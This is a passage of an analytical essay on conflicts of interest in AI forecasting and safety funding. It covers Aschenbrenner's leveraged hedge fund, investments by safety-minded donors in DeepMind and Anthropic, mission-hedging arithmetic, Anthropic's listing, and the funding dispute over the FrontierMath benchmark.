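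Most of the letter is a new forecast. Aschenbrenner expects superhuman AI researchers by the end of 2027 and superintelligence in 2028. He predicts that Claude will have automated 95% of Anthropic's research and development by November 2027. He got this date by fitting S-shaped curves to ratings of how much research Claude can do and extending them. He admits that no task has yet received the highest rating, so the last curve is an assumption, as was the threshold for AGI in his essay.

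He also expects Anthropic and OpenAI to have combined revenue of more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Their revenue would reach $1 trillion if 50,000 people each spent $20 million a year on AI, about what he estimates a typical Anthropic researcher uses. But Anthropic doesn't earn revenue from its own staff's use, so their usage isn't evidence that customers would pay that much.

International Business Times UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026) reports that he forecast annualized revenue of $1.2 trillion for Anthropic alone by the end of 2027, or $420 billion if governments restrict AI. In October the figure was $81 billion. Anthropic's revenue had grown 47% in the third quarter, and 14 more months at that pace would bring the annualized figure to about $490 billion. That would be a sixfold increase, but still much closer to his forecast with restrictions than to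 his main one.

The letter moved at least one share price. Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* reports that SharonAI rose more than 50% after it circulated. If the fund still held the shares, it profited from readers' reactions before anyone could know whether the forecast was right. But it can't rely on such gains, because readers who buy because of what Aschenbrenner writes can also sell when they think he is in trouble, as they did in July.

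### Was it the leverage or the thesis?

Aschenbrenner blames how he built the fund, not his view of AI. He says leverage turned a setback into a near-disaster and that July's crash had no fundamental cause. He has a point, since nothing that month showed AI progress slowing. But Mint's *From Nvidia to gold, why this 25-year-old investor sees a $500 trillion* quotes him as saying July "should have been a 50%+ drawdown." By his own account, a better-built fund would still have lost at least half its value. Leverage forced him to sell, but most of the loss came from his concentration on a few kinds of AI company.

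The bets against software companies also came from the thesis. He thought AI would soon make many of them worthless, but their shares rose. He concedes in the letter that being too early is the same as being wrong. He may yet be right, but a short seller whose prediction comes true two years late can run out of money first.

Critics think his confidence in the thesis led to the leverage. Cliff Asness, who runs the investment firm AQR, joked to The Free Press that "You never go full Kelly." The Kelly criterion is a formula for how much to bet. In its simplest form for investors, the leverage that makes money grow fastest in the long run is

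L = m / s²

where m is the expected yearly return above the cost of borrowing and s is the volatility, or typical size of yearly swings. If m is 40% and s is 50%, the best leverage is 1.6. An investor who wrongly believes that m is 100% will choose leverage of four.

Long-run growth at any leverage is L·m − ½L²s², ignoring interest on the investor's own money. If the true m is 40%, leverage of 1.6 produces a gain of about 38% in a typical year, while leverage of four produces a loss of about 33%. The shares are a good investment in both cases, and the second investor loses money only because overconfidence led them to borrow too much. Nobody outside the fund knows whether Aschenbrenner used this formula, but it supports the critics' argument. If investors decide how much to borrow based on their confidence in a thesis, their leverage depends on that thesis.

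A forecast for 2027 or 2028 also doesn't show how prices will move in the meantime. Suppose a share will most likely triple in two years, with volatility of 60%. In the standard random-walk model of share prices, there is about a 40% chance that it will at some point fall 25% below the purchase price, which would wipe out a buyer with fourfold leverage. A buyer with twofold leverage would be wiped out only by a 50% fall, which has about a 10% chance, while a buyer without debt could wait for the forecast to come true.

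Aschenbrenner's own latest forecasts are a reason not to borrow much. He gives a 10% chance that governments will shut AI down completely after a catastrophe, and thinks shares could then fall by 80%. Such a fall would wipe out any fund whose shares were worth more than 1.25 times its own money, unless other bets made up for the loss. At the start of July 2026, his long positions alone were worth 1.6 times the fund's own money.

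## Can safety work be funded by betting on AI progress?

Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety before he ran a hedge fund, isn't the only person from that field whose wealth rises when AI improves. Several people who worried early about the dangers of AI also funded the companies that built it. Investments whose returns rise as AI becomes more capable are called capabilities investments. Defenders say they give careful people a voice in AI companies and pay for safety research. Critics say they speed up the development of dangerous AI and give the people who warn about AI a financial reason to want it to advance.

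### From DeepMind to Anthropic

The venture capitalist Peter Thiel was the first major investor in DeepMind, the London company that Demis Hassabis co-founded in 2010. Thiel invested about $2.25 million, according to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023). Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $600 million. Pulse Nigeria's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, which draws on British company records, shows that Thiel's Founders Fund held 27% of the shares at the time of the sale, worth about $164 million.

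Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune from Skype, held much less. In a forum comment, *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he says his fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1%, which would have been worth about $6 million. Tallinn had doubted that AI was dangerous until he spent four hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2009. After that, he invested in AI companies because he considered the technology a threat.

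Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, a grant, so it had no shares to profit from. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) describes a grant of $30 million over three years, under which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. It also discloses that the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic.

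Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune finances Open Philanthropy, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit (Anthropic, 2021). Sam Bankman-Fried led the second round, according to Anthropic. It raised $580 million, including $500 million from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange he ran. Bankman-Fried was also a prominent member of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with each donation and has long funded AI safety. Some of the money missing from FTX customers' accounts went into startups such as Anthropic, according to HeadTopics' *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall*, a repost of a newspaper article.

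The Swiss nonprofit that invested in both rounds is now called Macroscopic Ventures, after a period as Polaris Ventures. It had about $200 million in assets in July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*, and gave about $30 million in grants in 2025, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. Jonas Vollmer, who contributed to *AI 2027*, works there as a venture capitalist. When Astral Codex Ten introduced the scenario's team, it cited the Anthropic investment as a credential, calling it a "more practical form of successful AI forecasting."

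Aschenbrenner's fund was a much later investor. In May 2026 Anthropic listed Situational Awareness LP among the significant investors in a $65 billion round.

### What the listing was worth

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The company sold 980 million of them at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Each of the seven co-founders owned about 1.4%, worth roughly $20 billion at that price and $24 billion by the end of the first day, according to The National's *How Anthropic co-founders and investors are expected to make billions* (2026). The article also cites an estimate that about 5,100 of the 5,300 employees held more than $1 million of stock.

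Much of this money may go to charity. The founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund (KSL, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). But the founders' pledges are voluntary, and they can withdraw them (Dagens PS, *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, in Swedish). The share price also fell below $83 within a week, and most employees can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.

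The donations also won't all go to AI safety. The organizations preparing for them also work on global poverty and animal welfare. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, expects much more money for such causes and in July raised its commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell to $1 billion. The listing has made safety donors and their colleagues very rich, but how much safety research it will fund is still uncertain.

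### Does the money buy influence?

Tallinn's original plan was to "displace money that doesn't care." A cautious investor who takes the place of an indifferent one may give the company better advice and put less pressure on it for quick profits. By 2023 he thought the plan had failed. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he said he was disappointed when Anthropic and other companies he had funded did not sign an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had organized the letter. Anthropic said it had a policy of not signing petitions.

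Investors often get less power than the price of their shares suggests. FTX paid $500 million for non-voting stock in Anthropic. Founders Fund owned more of DeepMind than Hassabis did and had a representative on the board, but DeepMind's founders always held a majority of the seats. Tallinn chose not to take a seat on Anthropic's board and argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser, a safety researcher at Open Philanthropy, as someone who shared his worries.

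The OpenAI grant is a better test because influence was its main purpose. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership and planned to check whether its involvement had made "concrete differences" to what OpenAI did. Outsiders still can't tell whether it did. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one participant says it is hard to show what any board member changed. Another recalls that Sam Altman was happy to have Open Philanthropy on the board and wasn't selling a seat to close a deal. If so, Karnofsky might have had much the same influence for less money.

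In an interview quoted in *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, Karnofsky defended his seat on OpenAI's board as a way to help with the company's governance at a crucial early time. He also mentioned that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world. Private advice may have prevented mistakes that never became public, but the public record contains no decision that one of these companies clearly made because a safety-minded investor wanted it.

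### Being rich when it matters

The argument from returns doesn't require the investor to have any influence. Tallinn describes his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety." His reasons, given in the comment thread *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, are that well-known AI founders can raise money without him, that he gives more when he is richer, and that the world needs his giving more if AI progresses quickly.

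His last reason is the idea behind mission hedging, which means choosing investments that pay most in the scenarios where a donor's cause most needs money. Suppose a donor must pay for safety work in five years and thinks fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. The example below uses invented numbers to compare two portfolios, each worth $150 million on average. A unit of good is what $1 million achieves if progress is slow.

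| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares are worth | $150 million | $150 million | $150 million |
| AI shares are worth | $240 million | $60 million | $150 million |
| Good done by each $1 million | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Total good, with ordinary shares | 450 | 150 | 300 |
| Total good, with AI shares | 720 | 60 | 390 |

The AI shares do 30% more good without earning any more on average. If W is the donor's wealth and v is the good each $1 million does, then

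average good = (average W) × (average v) + Cov(W, v)

The covariance, Cov(W, v), is positive when the donor tends to be richer when money is most useful. Here it is 90, equal to the difference between the two portfolios. A donor could therefore accept a somewhat lower average return on AI shares and still do more good than with the other portfolio.

The donor also has to be able to sell in time. If she can spend only part of her AI shares before fast progress makes it too late for safety work, their advantage over ordinary shares shrinks. If she can spend less than 75% of them, the ordinary shares do more good. Tallinn concedes that his policy works badly if AI arrives very soon, because he can't easily sell stakes in private companies. Anthropic's employees have a milder version of the same problem until their shares unlock in spring 2027.

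The calculation also assumes that each $1 million does 3 units of good in the fast world. It might do less, because thousands of other donors would have grown rich from the same shares and would be competing to fund the same few researchers. If it did only 0.5 units, the AI shares would do 90 units of good on average and the ordinary shares 112.5, so the hedge would reduce the average good done. This is a real possibility after Anthropic's listing. In the Associated Press article that KSL published, Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects, says that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard."

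AI shares can also fall while AI improves, as Aschenbrenner's investors learned in July 2026. FTX's stake in Anthropic shows how much returns depend on being able to wait. FTX's bankruptcy managers sold two-thirds of the shares for $880 million in March 2024, according to Malay Mail's *Bankrupt FTX sells stake in hot AI startup Anthropic* (2024), and received about $1.3 billion for the whole stake. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic’s $81 Billion IPO Is the Biggest Ever* estimates that the whole stake would have been worth about $37 billion at the listing price, 74 times what FTX paid.

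Mission hedging makes sense for a donor who can sell quickly, doesn't borrow, and has found safety work that more money would speed up. The case for it is much weaker when the investment is in a startup whose shares may be impossible to sell for five years.

### Can a small investor make AI cheaper to build?

Someone who buys listed AI shares usually pays another investor, so the company receives nothing directly. It gains only if the purchase raises the share price and the company later sells more shares. Suppose the investor spends A on a company worth V, the price rises by k percent for each 1% of the company that the investor takes off the market, and the company then sells shares worth S. The extra money it raises is about

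k × (A / V) × S

For a company like Anthropic, where V is $1.5 trillion and S is $81.3 billion, a $10 million purchase adds about $540,000 if k is 1. If other investors readily sell their shares when the price rises, k might be 0.1, and the purchase would add about $54,000. Either way, the price rises by less than a thousandth of a percent, which wouldn't change any company's plans.

The effect on the company's cost of capital is negligible, but with k at 1, the company still gets five cents for every dollar the donor invests, however small the investment. If the shares double and the donor gives the $10 million profit to safety research, the trade looks good unless a dollar spent on capabilities does nearly 20 times as much harm as a dollar of safety research does good.

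Early rounds are different because the money goes straight to the company. Tallinn thinks Anthropic would have raised as much from venture capital firms in 2021, perhaps on better terms. A critic in the thread replied that the safety community also gave Anthropic its approval, which could have helped it recruit. Tallinn agreed this was plausible but was unsure it had happened.

The later history gives some reason to doubt that the money was so easy to replace. Singh reports in *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains* that individuals, including some from effective altruism, dominated the early rounds. The first venture capital firm to lead a round was Spark Capital in 2023, which invested at the urging of one partner while several other firms were more interested in OpenAI. But Tallinn believes that Anthropic's founders didn't want investors' demand for profit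 to shape their early strategy, so venture firms may have been absent because the founders didn't ask them to invest.

FTX's contribution was probably the hardest to replace, since it made up 86% of the second round. If there was a 20% chance that nobody else would have supplied the money, FTX added an expected $100 million to Anthropic's budget. The same reasoning hardly applies to Situational Awareness LP in 2026, when large institutions were competing to invest. A former strategist in effective altruism told Fortune in 2025 that a fund of its size was "meaningfully providing capital." But the fund then held mostly listed shares, so most of its money had gone to the shares' previous owners rather than to the companies.

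The argument that someone else would have invested is also less convincing when many people use it. If 30 safety-minded investors each assume that the other 29 will invest anyway, each can call their own money harmless, even though the company might not exist without the whole group. Tallinn accepts this as a fair criticism of his policy.

### When the forecaster owns the shares

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans or take part in something he thought raised the risk of catastrophe. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. Mission hedging can't remove this problem, because a stake that is worth most when AI moves fast loses value when a campaign to slow it down succeeds. In the example above, the donor with AI shares has $180 million more in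 the fast world.

Aschenbrenner's fund set off a debate among effective altruists in 2024 about funding safety work this way. One forum writer worried that he and his investors would profit from faster progress even if safety suffered, and that backers such as Patrick Collison seemed to care more about economic growth than about risk. The writer also saw a case for the fund, because safety causes needed more sources of money and running it might teach Aschenbrenner a great deal about the industry. He had also given up OpenAI equity rather than sign a nondisclosure agreement, which suggests that he doesn't always put money first.

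Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and a friend of Aschenbrenner's, told Fortune that the fund was a "theory of change", because betting on his own forecast would get people in finance to listen to him. Investors tend to trust people who share their losses. Aschenbrenner had almost all his wealth in the fund, so he had a strong reason to get the forecast right. But he also profits when readers believe him, whether or not he is right, as the jump in SharonAI's shares after his November letter showed. A former OpenAI researcher was harsher, saying that Aschenbrenner either had stopped worrying about extinction or was arguably being disingenuous.

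The *AI 2027* case is weaker. A scenario in which AI companies soon become enormously powerful could raise the value of Macroscopic's Anthropic shares. But in one of its endings AI kills almost everyone, and the team has since recommended a slowdown, which would probably lower that value. Vollmer was one member of the team, and the investment belongs to a nonprofit. Readers should know about the tie, but it doesn't explain the forecast's conclusions.

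Anthropic's founders have much more at stake. Jack Clark, who told Congress that powerful AI could arrive by early 2027, owns shares worth about $20 billion at the listing price. So does Jared Kaplan, who objected in December 2026 to OpenAI's idea of limiting AI by how well it predicts text. A policy that cut Anthropic's value by 30% would cost each of them about $6 billion on paper, though they have pledged to give most of their wealth away. Kaplan's technical objections may well be correct, and people can check them without trusting him. A forecast is harder to check, so an official has more reason to care what the forecaster owns. Likewise, Amodei's call to slow AI development deserves some extra weight because a slowdown could reduce his wealth.

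### Who pays for the test?

Forecasters depend on people who measure AI, and those people can also have conflicts of interest. For example, OpenAI paid for Epoch AI to develop the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Sarma and colleagues report that the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this, and that it became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score.

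OpenAI's access to the answers doesn't prove that it trained on them, and a difficult benchmark is expensive to make, so it is natural for a rich company to fund one. Epoch AI published a clarification in January 2025. The secrecy did more damage than the payment, because contributors who knew about the arrangement might have refused to take part or asked for a set of problems that OpenAI couldn't see, and forecasters could have treated o3's score with more caution.

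A benchmark can mislead even when nobody is paid. In 2025 Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick for conversation and submitted it to a public leaderboard, but the version it released was substantially different. Sarma and colleagues conclude that institutions that forecast AI should be independent of the companies they make forecasts about. METR's unpaid evaluations come closer to that independence than FrontierMath did, but METR still needs the companies' permission to access their models.

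### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling it "not a safe AI company." The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement's organizers also object that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally if necessary. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to go faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

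Amodei had already answered part of this charge in September, when he proposed that AI companies slow down together under outside inspection. On that view, a company that stops alone mostly gives up its lead. This is a reasonable defense of dropping a one-sided pledge, but it also lets Anthropic keep racing as long as its rivals refuse to agree, and its shareholders now benefit in the meantime.

Tallinn gave a different reply in 2023, before the charge existed in this form. He called Anthropic "way more safety conscious" than any other AI company he had seen, but he wasn't sure that Anthropic, or anyone else, should be doing such dangerous work. Much of the dispute comes from treating these two views as incompatible, when a company can be more careful than all its competitors and still be unsafe.

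Investors seem to have ignored the statement, since the shares opened 34% above the listing price. The damage to credibility may be greater among officials, who have to decide whether a warning from Anthropic is advice or advertising. The range of people who signed suggests that many outside the industry no longer take the company's concern for safety at face value. But there is little evidence that officials discount safety advice for this reason. When the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan complained about *AI 2027*, he was angry about its dates, not about anyone's investments.

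### Disclosure, divestment or separate roles

Disclosure is the easiest remedy and would have prevented most of the FrontierMath dispute, but it is also easy to abandon. Open Philanthropy published its staff's ties to OpenAI in March 2017, but by that August it had generally stopped publishing such ties. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that some disclosures seemed to invade the privacy of staff and grantees without much need. That concern is fair for friendships, but much less so for shareholdings. The critic in Tallinn's thread suggested that investors also publish their worries about a company before they invest, so that engineers considering a job there could read them.

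Divestment removes the incentive, which disclosure can't do, but it passes the shares to someone else. The largest buyer of FTX's stake was a company affiliated with Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and another was Jane Street. FTX's customers needed the money, so the sale was right for them. But a safety donor who sold the same shares to the same buyers would have replaced an investor who cares about safety with investors who may not, the reverse of what Tallinn set out to do. The donor would also have missed most of the gain.

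Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, chose a middle course in 2025 by moving their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit personally. This deals with the suspicion that they want to get richer, but the nonprofit's budget still rises and falls with Anthropic's value. They haven't named the nonprofit, so outsiders can't see what it pays for.

The OpenAI Foundation has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Most of its roughly $130 billion consists of a 26% stake in OpenAI, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge*. Pushing OpenAI to slow down could shrink the foundation's endowment.

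Separating the roles looks like the best of the three, because it keeps the hedge and removes the conflict for the people whose judgment others rely on. Donors can own AI shares while the people who publish forecasts, test models or advise governments own none. Macroscopic, however, combines grantmaking and investing in one organization. Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures* describes a team of 14 that handles both, up to $100 million a year. On a team that small, anyone who assesses a grant for research critical of Anthropic probably knows what the Anthropic shares are worth.

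Even strict separation leaves an indirect tie through the funding for evaluators' salaries. If Anthropic's founders and employees become the largest donors to AI safety, groups that test Anthropic's models may come to depend on people who own its shares. Such groups could limit how much they accept from the staff of any one developer. Similarly, Open Philanthropy was often reluctant in 2017 to provide too large a share of any organization's budget, though it admitted that it had not always avoided this in AI safety.
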